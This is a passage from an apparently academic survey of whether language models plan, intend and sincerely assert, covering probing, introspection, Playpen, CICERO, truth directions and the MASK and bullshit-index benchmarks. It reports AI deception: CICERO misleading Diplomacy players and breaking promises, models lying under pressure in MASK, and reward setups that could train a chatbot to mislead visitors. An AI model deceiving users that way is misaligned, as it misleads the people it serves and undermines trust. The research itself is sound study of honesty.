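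Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, narrowed the question down to a single yes-or-no answer. They asked Qwen3-4B whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model had to fill in a five-line template, with two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and finally a verdict of "yes" or "no". Before each token, the researchers calculated

δ = S(yes) − S(no)

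where S is the logarithm of the total probability the model gives to a set of wordings for that answer. If the wordings for "yes" have a probability of 0.6 and those for "no" 0.03, δ is log 20, or about 3, and "yes" has 95% of the probability that the two answers share. The researchers counted the model as committed from the first token at which the eventual answer had at least 88% of this shared probability and never fell behind afterwards.

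On average, the model was committed 17 tokens before its verdict. The lead was 20 tokens with a differently worded template, and again 17 when the answers were "affirmative" and "negative". When the task was to say whether one pair of numbers has a larger sum than another, the lead was 31 tokens. Only 84% of those answers were correct, and the model had sometimes committed early to a wrong one, so δ tracks the answer the model will give rather than the true one. Three other models with 3 to 9 billion parameters also committed early, but the experiments did not test whether early commitment increases with size.

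The lead is less impressive for the even-or-odd question than it sounds. In half the runs it was ten tokens or fewer, and by then the model may already have written the total, or even the word "odd". The comparison task is more striking. There the model was committed after about five tokens on average, too early to have written out both sums. (Whether the working it wrote afterwards still did anything is a question about the faithfulness of stated reasoning.)

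The study also doesn't identify a state that causes the answer. Zhang and colleagues tried to change the verdict by adding a vector to the model's activity. At the strongest setting they report, this moved δ by about 0.12 on average, but δ typically had to move about 2.6 for the preferred answer to switch. No final verdict changed. Models evidently settle some content before they express it, but the causal evidence is much weaker than it is for rhymes.

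### Reporting what it meant to say

People can usually tell a slip of the tongue from what they meant to say. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey, who led the rhyme study, tested whether Claude models can do something similar. Lindsey showed a model a sentence, asked for a word that came to mind, and then filled in the model's reply with a random word, such as "bread" (a technique called prefilling). Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. Models typically replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

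A model could work this out from the text alone, since "bread" has nothing to do with the sentence. To test whether it also draws on its earlier activity, Lindsey injected the concept of bread by recording the model's activity just before it replied to "Tell me about bread", subtracting the average for other words, and adding the result to its activity while it processed the sentence. The text of the conversation stayed the same, but the stored activity from before the prefill now resembled that of a model about to talk about bread. If the model judged only by the text, its answer should not change. But Claude Opus 4.1 became more likely to accept "bread" as intended, and it made up a reason for having thought of it.

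Lindsey repeated this with 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and compared the results with those from injecting nothing or injecting an unrelated word. Injecting the matching concept after the prefill, during the question about the accident, did not have a similar effect. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence, in case the injection had overwritten it. These controls make it likely that the model's answer depends partly on what was active before the word appeared.

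It is harder to say whether that activity was an intention. Lindsey suggests that the model may compare the word in its reply with the next word it had predicted. In a chatbot, that prediction normally produces the word, so it partly functions as an intention to say it, though it need not involve any aim for the hearer. Alternatively, the injection may have made bread a natural association with the sentence. The model could then have judged the question afresh and still accepted the word, without consulting anything like an earlier choice. The copying test shows that the words of the sentence survived the injection, but it doesn't show whether their associations changed.

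The model's new answer was also false, because Lindsey had chosen the word and the model's explanation for it was invented. So even if the report depends on the model's own activity, it can be wrong about where a word came from.

In a related test, Lindsey told models that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether they noticed one. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 both noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated this kind of detection in large open models, but found that the models could notice something unusual without reliably identifying it, and often made up a concept. This does not directly challenge the prefill experiment, where a matching concept had more effect than an unrelated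 one. But a vague sense that something was wrong would be enough for a model to call a prefill an accident, even if it couldn't say which word it would have produced itself.

G. and Lindsey confirmed that models can report when somebody else has written part of their reply. They also found that this ability uses a different mechanism from the one that lowers a model's entropy on its own text. The reporting mechanism becomes active only right before the model has to make the judgement, which suggests that the model checks its earlier words when asked rather than keeping a running record of which ones it chose.

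Lindsey's comparison of Claude models found the largest prefill effect in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable models tested, and a smaller effect in many others. This isn't evidence that the effect grows steadily with capability, because the models also differed in their post-training. On the injected-thought test, the other models' performance did not closely follow their capability, and models without post-training detected injected thoughts at a rate no higher than their false-alarm rate. Reports about intended words therefore have some experimental support, but they are unreliable and seem to depend heavily on post-training.

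### Knowing what the hearer wants

A plan to affect a hearer would have to take account of that particular hearer. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) studied one part of this ability, whether a model represents what a user hopes to get by sending a message. In Kwon's examples, someone shares a finished project, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition ("I'm proud of this one") or criticism ("Be blunt"). Both messages end with the same words about the birdhouse, and Kwon measured the model's activity after those words.

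Kwon trained a probe to tell the two intentions apart, then tested it on messages with wordings that were not in its training data. In each of six models, with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, the probe classified every message correctly at its best layer. A classifier that only counted words did no better than chance. Kwon then removed the explicit requests, so that only the context suggested what the user wanted. A birdhouse might be a birthday present for the user's mother, which suggests that the user wants appreciation, or part of a portfolio, which suggests that the user wants criticism. The probe was still right 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 65% for the word-counting classifier.

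The models often failed to act on this information. Kwon gave each model 60 messages from users who wanted recognition and measured how often the model replied without offering unrequested feedback. Kwon then repeated the test while adding a vector for the desired intention to each model's activity.

| Model | Respected the user's wish by default | With the added vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
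| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

In the first three models, the improvement was well outside the margin of error. Qwen2.5-3B also improved to 93% when Kwon gave it an explicit instruction, but telling it vaguely to "consider what this person is looking for" reduced its score to 45%. Three people judged a sample of the replies without knowing which came from the altered model, and they confirmed the improvement. In the two smaller Qwen models, Kwon tried 48 random vectors of the same strength, and none had as large an effect.

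It remains doubtful whether the vector stands for the user's intention. When Kwon added it for users who had asked for blunt criticism, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B mostly stopped giving any, as one would expect if the vector simply suppressed feedback. Kwon reasonably replies that a vector fitted to the feedback behaviour itself points in a nearly unrelated direction, but this doesn't remove the doubt. With another pair of intentions, wanting support or wanting help with a problem, the probe still worked to some extent, but the added vector had no more effect than random ones. The causal evidence therefore comes mainly from one kind of request, in messages that Kwon wrote for the experiments.

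Stone and Stojnić worry that a reward based on raters in general doesn't follow the wishes of the person now typing. A model's representation of those wishes partly answers this worry. The probe also worked on two of the models before any post-training, so they had learned to track the user's wishes from ordinary text. Larger models were not always better at acting on those wishes, since Mistral 7B and the even smaller Phi-3.5-mini did better than Qwen2.5-14B. Kwon also tested a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, which respected the user's wish 78% of the time.

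But in Kwon's experiment the model is the hearer and represents someone else's goal, whereas Grice's analysis concerns the speaker's own. A model could represent what a user wants without intending to help achieve it. To test the model directly as a speaker, researchers would look for a state that represents a change it is trying to bring about in the user, such as the visitor's learning that the Prado closes at eight. Altering that state should affect which words the model chooses and whether it explains again when the visitor misunderstands. Neither Kwon's study nor those on rhymes, commitment and prefills includes such a test, so they offer no direct evidence that models, small or large, plan an effect on the hearer.

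## Training models to get a message across

In ordinary post-training, a rater or a reward model scores the text of a reply. A model can earn a high score without aiming at any effect on the reader's beliefs. Developers could instead reward the model when a reader acts correctly on its message.

### Choosing words for a listener

The Rational Speech Act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, is a mathematical account of speakers who choose words for their effect on a listener. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set it out as three equations:

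- Literal listener: L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) · ⟦u⟧(s)
- Speaker: S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α [log L₀(s | u) − C(u)])
- Pragmatic listener: L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) · S₁(u | s)

Here, s is what the speaker wants to convey and u is an utterance. P(s) is how likely the listener thought s was before hearing u, and ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if u is true of s and 0 if it isn't. C(u) is the effort of saying u, and α sets how strictly the speaker sticks to the best utterance. The sign ∝ means the results have to be rescaled to add up to 1.

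Suppose a blue square, a blue circle and a green square lie on a table. The speaker has one of them in mind and may say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". All words cost the same, α is 1, and the listener has no prior expectation. On hearing "blue", the literal listener gives the blue square and the blue circle a probability of 1/2 each. On hearing "circle", he is certain. A speaker who means the blue circle therefore finds "circle" twice as useful as "blue", and says it two times out of three. The same calculation for each object gives her choices:

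| Object she means | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The pragmatic listener reads down the column for "blue" and finds 1/2 for the blue square and 1/3 for the blue circle, which rescale to 0.6 and 0.4. In effect, he reasons that the speaker would probably have said "circle" if she had meant the circle. If α is 4, she prefers the more informative word more strongly, and the listener's confidence in the blue square rises to 0.89. If α is 1 but he starts out thinking the blue circle is twice as likely as the blue square, he favors the circle, 0.57 to 0.43.

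The speaker in these equations satisfies something like clause (a) of Grice's analysis, since she picks words for their effect on what the listener will believe, but the other two clauses are missing. *Conversational Implicatures* (2025) objects that she plans for a listener who attends only to literal meaning, an assumption that suits a language of four words but hardly any real conversation. One could add a second speaker who plans for the pragmatic listener. When she says "blue" for the blue square, she counts on him to work out why she chose that word, so her success depends on his recognising what she is trying to do, which is close to clause (c). But the equations only predict which words a speaker chooses, and a stored table of answers could produce the same choices.

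### Learning from word games

In the party game Taboo, one player describes a target word without using it or certain related words, and the other has three guesses. *Playpen* (Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues, 2025) gives an example played by people, in which the target is "ugly". The first clue is something "not pleasing to the eye", and the partner guesses "eyesore". The clue-giver then explains that the target is more a quality of a person or thing than a nuisance, and the partner guesses correctly.

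Playpen is software in which language models play such games and learn from the results. A program called the game master gives each player separate instructions, passes messages between them and enforces the rules. It also computes the reward, so the models can't earn it by pleasing a rater. In Taboo, the reward is 1/n if the guesser finds the word on guess n, and 0 if all three guesses fail. Correctly guessing "ugly" on the second try would earn 0.5.

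Horst and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on seven games:

- Taboo;
- a reference game, in which one player describes a grid and the other picks it out of three;
- an image game, in which one player dictates a grid and the other draws it;
- Private-Shared, in which the model plays a customer giving details to, for example, a travel agent; and
- three versions of the word puzzle Wordle.

They held back other games for testing. They count eight but name and report only seven: Codenames, a text adventure, a matching game called MatchIt, a question game called GuessWhat, and three versions of a map exploration game.

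For imitation, they trained the model on about 7,000 examples from games that various models had won. They also tried adding pairs of plays, one better than the other, to teach the model to prefer the better one. For reinforcement learning, the model played each game eight times from the same start and was trained to favor the plays that scored above the average for those eight. Each game score below is the percentage of games a model finished within the rules, multiplied by the average quality of its play in those games. The last column is the average score on two standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

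| Training | New rounds of the training games | Held-out games | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 24.6 | 41.9 |
| Imitation | 40.1 | 22.5 | 30.0 |
| Imitation, then pairs of single turns | 33.3 | 21.0 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.9 | 33.9 | 41.5 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 24.3 | 31.8 | 42.8 |

Imitation doubled the model's score on familiar games, but it slightly lowered its score on unfamiliar ones and damaged its general abilities. Reinforcement learning taught the model less about the familiar games but more that it could use elsewhere. Model size may matter as much as method, though. Imitation raised the score of a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, on the held-out games from 47.4 to 54.4, and Horst and colleagues lacked the resources to try reinforcement learning on it.

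The reinforcement learning also left out most of what a speaker does. In Taboo, the reference game and the image game, Llama only guessed or followed instructions, so it was rewarded for understanding messages, not for getting them across. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave the clues and instructions. If Llama had learned both roles at once, its partner would have changed with every update. In Private-Shared, Llama did supply information, but the reward left out most of what that game's score measures.

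In the tests, Llama played both roles. Its quality score in Codenames, where one player gives clues and the other guesses, rose from 16 to 31 out of 100. Practice as a hearer may have made it a better speaker, but the score doesn't separate the two roles. Some of the other gains had little to do with communication. In one map game, where the player must draw the map in a strict format, the share of games Llama finished rose from 20% to 78%.

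Other teams have since trained models on Playpen for a competition, the LM Playschool Challenge, and two of them described their entries in August 2026. In *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good*, Huq and Madhyastha (2026) trained a model with 2 billion parameters by imitation, in stages. They first trained it on whole winning games, which raised the share of games it could finish from 29% to 86%. Training on single turns then improved its play, as did training on a small set of examples that a larger model had checked or turned into exercises in correcting mistakes. In the official results, the model's score rose by 32.9 points on hidden rounds of familiar games, but by only 6.5 on unfamiliar kinds of game.

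Li (2026), in *Acquire, Repair, Preserve*, started from the same model and corrected specific mistakes in Wordle, such as repeating a rejected guess. The score on unfamiliar games rose from 3.7 to 7.9, and over four fifths of the improvement came from variants of Wordle. Li also reports that seven of the eleven entries did worse on unfamiliar games than the models they started from. The best entry scored 30.0 on those games, while the untrained 27-billion-parameter model it started from scored 43.5.

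Neither team's final model went through the kind of reinforcement learning that worked best in Playpen, so these two entries don't test Playpen's most encouraging result. Li's model learned a little from its own play, through fewer than 80 pairs of better- and worse-scoring replies in Wordle. Li also tried reinforcement learning, but a software fault discarded every update. The challenge does show that a model can easily get better at particular word games without becoming a better communicator in general.

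### CICERO's explicit intents

In 2022 Meta built CICERO, a system whose messages started from a separate plan. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs and then all move at once, and they don't have to do what they said they would. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) describes a planner that chose moves and a language model that wrote the messages. For each message, the planner gave the language model an "intent", a list of moves for CICERO and the player it was addressing.

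The 2.7-billion-parameter language model learned from 40,408 online games containing about 12.9 million messages. Those messages came without intents, so Bakhtin and colleagues had to infer them. The moves that followed were unreliable evidence, because players lie and change their plans, so the researchers trained another model to predict moves from conversations that appeared truthful. This model labelled each message with the moves most likely to follow if the talk ended there in agreement. In a small test, the labels matched what the messages said 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method. The language model then learned to predict each message from the conversation, the board and the label.

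During play, the planner supplied the intents. It predicted what other players would do by assuming that each of them maximises

U = u(π) − λ · D(π ‖ τ)

where π gives the probability of each possible move, u(π) is what the player can expect to gain, and τ is a forecast based on how people have moved after similar conversations. D measures how far π departs from τ, and λ sets how much that matters. The planner then chose CICERO's own moves. For the player it was addressing, it chose whichever of that player's likely moves would help CICERO most. If the plan was for CICERO to enter Bulgaria with an ally's help, the language model might write "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

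CICERO's average score over 40 games was more than double that of its human opponents. In 126 test situations, experts judged 93% of its messages consistent with its plan, compared with 83% when the language model was given the board but no intent. Finding Claude's plans for rhymes required searching inside the network, but CICERO's plan was explicit, and changing it changed the message. The plan specified only moves, including what the hearer should do, which is one kind of effect on a hearer. It did not include what the hearer should believe or recognise.

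CICERO's moves could differ from what it had said for several reasons. The language model sometimes wrote messages that contradicted CICERO's intent, and a filter meant to catch these messages found only 65% of them in a test. The planner also recomputed the intent whenever CICERO sent or received a message, and CICERO played the latest version, so it could make a promise that matched its plan and break it minutes later. CICERO's earlier messages did affect its choice of final moves, but the designers gave them a small weight so that it could switch to better moves.

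Bakhtin and colleagues call CICERO "largely honest". *AI Deception* (2023) disputes this with examples from CICERO's games. In one, CICERO, playing France, convinced England that it was protecting the North Sea and then told Germany that they were ready to attack. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues used software to look for broken promises in 24 new games against people. It detected them in 0.76% of CICERO's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. These rates are rough, since only about half of the detections were correct and the software couldn't recognise false offers of alliance. The human players, however, marked 14.4% of CICERO's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people.

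Talking also did little to help CICERO win. When Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of it play each other, the most useful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, the game's equivalent of points, which was within the margin of error. By comparison, playing as France, the easiest country, added 2.8.

Some later work has developed the planning side. DipLLM (2025) trains a language model to choose moves in Diplomacy by splitting each decision into smaller ones. Huq and Madhyastha adapted that idea to word games. David Schlangen, who also worked on Playpen, has proposed a modular design for agents. Many current agents write a plan before they send a message, which looks like CICERO's arrangement, but the same network usually writes the plan and the message.

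### Asking what the user means

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that their intents gave CICERO little control over when to ask a question or explain itself. Both are essential for an assistant, because users often leave out what it needs to know.

Training with a simple reward could teach a model when to ask a clarifying question. Suppose a user wants a room at "the Prado hotel" and there are two hotels of that name. The right booking earns 1 and each question subtracts 0.1. Guessing earns 0.5 on average, while asking first earns 0.9. If earlier messages had already made one hotel 95% likely, guessing would earn 0.95 and asking would lower the reward. To do well, the model has to track its uncertainty about this particular user. Stone and Stojnić doubt that a reward based on raters in general teaches this.

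*SpeakRL* (2025) rewards agents for asking at the right time and for asking the right thing, and reports that they completed more tasks with shorter conversations. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025), a Qwen-2.5 model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions before a writing task scored 0.65, up from 0.50. Training the model to imitate artificial conversations instead lowered its score to 0.46. As in Playpen, imitating successful conversations worked less well than rewarding results, though the use of artificial conversations may partly explain the difference. GPT-4o scored 0.57 after training on real meetings and brainstorming sessions, up from 0.51.

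Researchers have since studied several versions of the problem. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) covers open-ended conversation, *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) covers phrases that could refer to more than one thing, and *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) covers cases with little opportunity to ask.

People who talk to each other for a while also develop a shared vocabulary. In a classic experiment, partners describe abstract figures called tangrams to each other over several rounds, and a long description such as "the one that looks like a person skating" may shrink to "the skater". *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) reports a version by Zhao and Conwell, in which pairs of people improved from 77% to 80% correct over six rounds. Pairs of models, including GPT-4o and Claude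 Sonnet 4, formed no comparable conventions. The human improvement was small, and these models are more than a year old, so the experiment needs repeating.

The partner a model trains with also matters. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) points out that computational speakers that plan around a listener's changing knowledge have been tested only on simulated listeners, which never account for the possibility that the speaker has overlooked something. A model trained with such partners could learn to communicate well with software and still confuse people.

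### Whether winning takes an intention

A sceptic can reply that this training teaches coordination, not meaning. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (2025) traces the Rational Speech Act model back to the signalling games of the philosopher David Lewis, in which a sender picks a signal and a receiver acts on it. The players can succeed whenever their signals and actions match, whatever produces them. Bakhtin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which programs trained by playing with each other did very well at their task using a language nobody could interpret.

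Playpen's own data contain an even better example for the sceptic. The instructions for an early version of the reference game included a sample description, "Filled as T". In about 53% of the successful games from that version, the model describing the grid repeated this phrase, although none of the grids was shaped like a T. Its partner chose among three grids, so it would be right a third of the time by luck. Horst and colleagues discarded these games. Training on them would have taught the model that an empty phrase is a good description.

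So a win is poor evidence of an intention to communicate. But Taboo is closer to Grice's analysis than the answer about Madrid is. A visitor can learn the capital of Spain from a chatbot she treats as an atlas, but a guesser would conclude from "not pleasing to the eye" that the target is "ugly" only if she took the words as somebody's attempt to make her guess it. The clue works through the kind of recognition that clauses (b) and (c) describe. However, the rules of the game guarantee this recognition, so a clue-giver can benefit from it without representing it.

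A better test would examine how the clue-giver responds to a wrong guess. In the human game, the second clue corrected the mistake behind "eyesore". In a game that Llama played against itself before training, the target was "ordinary", the first guess was "norm", and the next clue was "Not fancy or special". This clue worked, but it would have suited any other wrong guess equally well. Researchers could rerun such a game from the same point with different wrong guesses. If the next clue changed each time to correct the specific misunderstanding, that would be good evidence that the model was aiming to change its partner's beliefs. It would still not show that the model intended its partner to recognise this aim.

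### Rewarding effects on people

The speaker in the Rational Speech Act model never says anything false, because a false utterance would make the literal listener rule out the state she wants to convey. That honesty depends on her wanting him to believe the truth. Suppose she gains whenever he believes some other state t. Her equation becomes

S₁(u) ∝ exp(α [log L₀(t | u) − C(u)])

In the example with three objects, a speaker who benefits when the hearer picks the green square says "green" two times out of three and "square" the rest of the time, whichever object he is looking for. Rewarding a model for changing a hearer's mind can therefore train it to inform or to deceive, depending on which change is rewarded. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) adds a term to the speaker's equation that is 1 if the norms of her speech act permit an utterance and 0 otherwise. Training would need something to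 supply that term, such as a separate reward for truth.

Taboo gives the clue-giver no reason to mislead, because both players win together. In Diplomacy, the players' interests conflict. CICERO had a filter that predicted how the other players would react to each possible message and dropped messages that would make its planned moves less effective. The designers wanted to stop it from telling a victim about a coming attack. But CICERO was therefore selecting messages partly by their effects on people, and messages that kept a victim unaware of an attack scored well.

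Wongkamjan and colleagues found that CICERO's suggestions changed a human player's plans 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for suggestions from other people. This is only weakly reassuring about current models because they are far more capable, and it would be even less reassuring if developers rewarded them directly for how users react.

Whether training rewards communication depends on how developers measure success. If a museum's chatbot earned its reward whenever a visitor said she had understood, a confident and friendly manner might be enough. If it earned the reward when she arrived before closing time, it could succeed by falsely telling her that the museum closes at noon. Developers would come closer to rewarding communication if they asked her afterwards when the museum closes and compared her answer with the real time. Even then, the chatbot would lose no reward for giving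 her a false ticket price, because nobody had asked her about that.

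## Whether models say what they internally represent as true

A museum's chatbot that gives a visitor the wrong ticket price may have the price wrong, or it may represent the right price internally and output a different one. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a third possibility in *On Bullshit*. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, a bullshitter pays no attention to it, like a student who hasn't done the reading and says whatever sounds clever. Some of what the student says may be true.

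Some philosophers argue that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in this sense, even when it is right. They say "soft" bullshit requires only indifference to truth, while "hard" bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about the speaker's aims. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. Without intentions, it doesn't intend to convey truths, and they think any intentions it does have follow from its being designed to produce convincing text. More tentatively, they also call the output hard bullshit, because the design makes ChatGPT seem like a person with beliefs and purposes.

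They foresee the objection that a rock has no intentions either, and answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces what look like claims. A thermometer is a harder case for them. It has no intentions, and its display looks like a claim, but the reading depends on the temperature and so isn't indifferent to it. The other half of their argument, which relies on ChatGPT's design, commits the redescription fallacy, because a system can track the truth as a means to predicting text, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*.

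The charge that language models are indifferent to truth therefore fails for any model that represents some claims as true and others as false, and whose output depends on the difference. Researchers have looked for both these representations and their effect on output.

### Reading truth off a model's activity

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied Meta's LLaMA-2 models using simple, undisputed statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". To choose where to measure, they ran a model on the true statement "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and copied its activity, one position at a time, into a run on the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada". Copying the activity from the end of the sentence shifted the model's output towards "TRUE", so they took their measurements there.

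Their simplest probe is a subtraction:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ is the model's average activity for true statements and μ⁻ its average for false ones. For a new statement with activity x, measured from the average of all statements, the probe gives the probability of truth as σ(θ·x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Real activity consists of thousands of numbers, but suppose it had only two. If true statements averaged (1, 0.5) and false ones (−1, −0.5), θ would be (2, 1). A statement with activity (0.5, −0.2) would score 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8, which gives a probability of 0.69.

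A probe of this kind might detect likely text rather than truth, because pretraining trains a model to estimate which text is likely. Negated sentences separate the two. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest LLaMA-2 model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. Across such sentences, truth and probability correlated at −0.63. Marks and Tegmark also trained a probe to tell likely text from unlikely text, and on some sets of statements it did worse than chance at telling true from false. By contrast, in the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", correctly classified more than 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

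To find out whether a model uses this information, they added θ to its activity while it judged false statements about Spanish words. They measured the effect as

(d* − d⁻) / (d⁺ − d⁻)

where d is the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", averaged over true statements (d⁺), over false statements (d⁻), and over false statements after the change (d*). If d⁺ were 0.8, d⁻ were −0.6 and the change raised the latter to 0.59, the effect would be 1.19/1.4, or 0.85. A score of 1 means that the model accepts false statements as confidently as true ones.

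In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the direction found from statements about cities and their negations to false statements scored 0.85. Subtracting it from true statements scored 0.97 for the opposite effect. Logistic regression, another common way to train a probe, classified the statements about as well, but its direction scored only 0.33 and 0.52. A probe can therefore classify statements accurately using a direction that the model uses relatively little.

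The direction for likely text scored 0.70 and 0.54, which complicates the result. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements, which may partly explain these scores. Marks and Tegmark also concede that undisputed statements can't be used to distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". And the model in this experiment was labelling sentences it had been given, so the fact that its verdicts depend on a representation of truth doesn't yet show that its own claims do.

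### When a representation of truth counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for calling such a state belief-like, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the state should mostly be right about matters on which we expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it should respect logic and survive rewording. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false.
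- Uniformity: the same method of reading it should work for cities, numbers and job applicants.
- Use: the model should rely on it when deciding what to output. If an intervention turned "umbrellas keep people dry" from true to false inside a model, it should stop recommending an umbrella.

Accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe has found what a model represents as true. In *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann re-examined a probe that had been right about more than 80% of common facts. When they added negated sentences, its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after they trained it on other negations. Coherence alone isn't enough either, because the probe could be tracking "most Westerners believe this", which behaves logically in much the same way as "this is true".

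Uniformity is the most debatable of the four. Herrmann and Levinstein defend it partly by arguing that a uniform state would be useful, since we could read a model's view on questions whose answers we don't know. But a model could track truth with one mechanism for geography and another for arithmetic, and its claims about geography could still be sincere.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found much of this piecemeal character in four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on plain statements about cities got nearly every negated statement backwards. By the middle layers, it handled both kinds. The probe failed on statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Training on two-city lists didn't help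 much, as the resulting probe had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city lists. (AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5.) A probe trained on five-city lists scored 0.82, so the model's activations did contain the information, but in a different form.

The wording of the prompt matters too. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the truth direction was almost at right angles to the one they found without the question. That seems to count against uniformity, but the question also brought the truth directions for different subjects closer together. A probe trained on sums with two operations became far better at judging facts about cities, with an average AUROC of 0.96. Perhaps these models form a more general verdict when asked for one. If so, a model might have a usable verdict about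 a claim it evaluates but none about a claim it produces in passing.

Sincerity depends on that second kind, a model's view of its own claims. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) therefore studied answers that the models themselves had given to quiz questions. Ordinary probes can rely on an answer's length or style instead of whether the model represents it as true. To prevent that, the researchers put "True" or "False" after each answer and trained a probe to tell whether the label was correct. Every kind of answer appeared equally often with a correct and an incorrect label, so the probe could not succeed by using only the answer or only the label.

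They trained the probes on one set of questions and tested them on two others. On those two sets, the new probes scored between 0.57 and 0.74 and beat ordinary probes in five of six comparisons. With Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary probe dropped from 0.77 on familiar questions to 0.54 on questions about obscure people and things, while the new one dropped from 0.76 to 0.65. The models were small, with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The result is good evidence that these models carry some general information about whether their own answers are right, but a score of 0.65 would be a poor basis for calling any particular answer a lie.

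Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four requirements and got more favourable results. In large models, their probes were highly accurate, and shifting the models' internal activity along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour. Training the probes on varied material produced directions that worked across subjects. The results were best for single attention heads. Coherence was only moderate, which fits other evidence of instability. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) found in 16 open models that small changes of framing can destabilise judgements of truth, and that invented claims absent from the models' training data produced internal activity much like that produced by facts.

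Together, these studies make it hard to argue that language models are indifferent to truth on plain matters of fact. They provide much less evidence about disputed questions, where there is no agreed answer to check a probe against, or about claims a model has to work out in several steps.

### Lying, error and indifference

A model can give a wrong answer even if it distinguished true from false partway through its processing. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that used activity from the twelfth layer of Llama 3 8B to tell unambiguous truths from lies with 94% accuracy. Later layers lost this information or held it in a form that a simple probe couldn't read.

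Richard Ren and colleagues built the MASK benchmark (2025) to distinguish lying from error using only a model's behaviour. They put the model in a situation that pressures it to say something false, such as instructions to protect a client's reputation, and record what it claims. In separate conversations, they ask the same question neutrally and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. They measure honesty by comparing the claim with the belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts. Suppose a museum is closed for repairs and a chatbot instructed to promote it tells a visitor that it is open. The chatbot is mistaken if it also answers "open" when asked neutrally, but if it answers "closed", MASK counts its claim to the visitor as a lie.

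Ren and colleagues found that leading models often lied under pressure, including models that did well on ordinary tests of truthfulness. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. The models tested are more than a year old, and newer ones may well lie at different rates. But the distinction between accuracy and honesty matters for any model, because a developer who improved only a model's knowledge could end up with a model that knows more and still lies.

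A model told to act as a press officer is playing a part, but that doesn't rule out lying, since a swindler who poses as a bank clerk is playing a part too. A more serious objection to MASK is that it can't distinguish lying from bullshitting. A press officer who would say the museum is open whatever the facts were contradicts her own belief whenever it is closed, even though she doesn't care whether what she says is true.

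*Machine Bullshit*, by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues (2025), measures this indifference over many claims. Their index is

B = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the probability a model gives to each proposition and whether it claims that the proposition is true. Suppose a shopping assistant puts the chance that a watch is waterproof at 0.9 for two watches and at 0.1 for two others. If it calls only the first two waterproof, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it calls only the other two waterproof, r is −1 and the index is again 0, because a consistent liar's words still depend on what he takes to be true. If it calls one watch from each pair waterproof, r is 0 and the index is 1.

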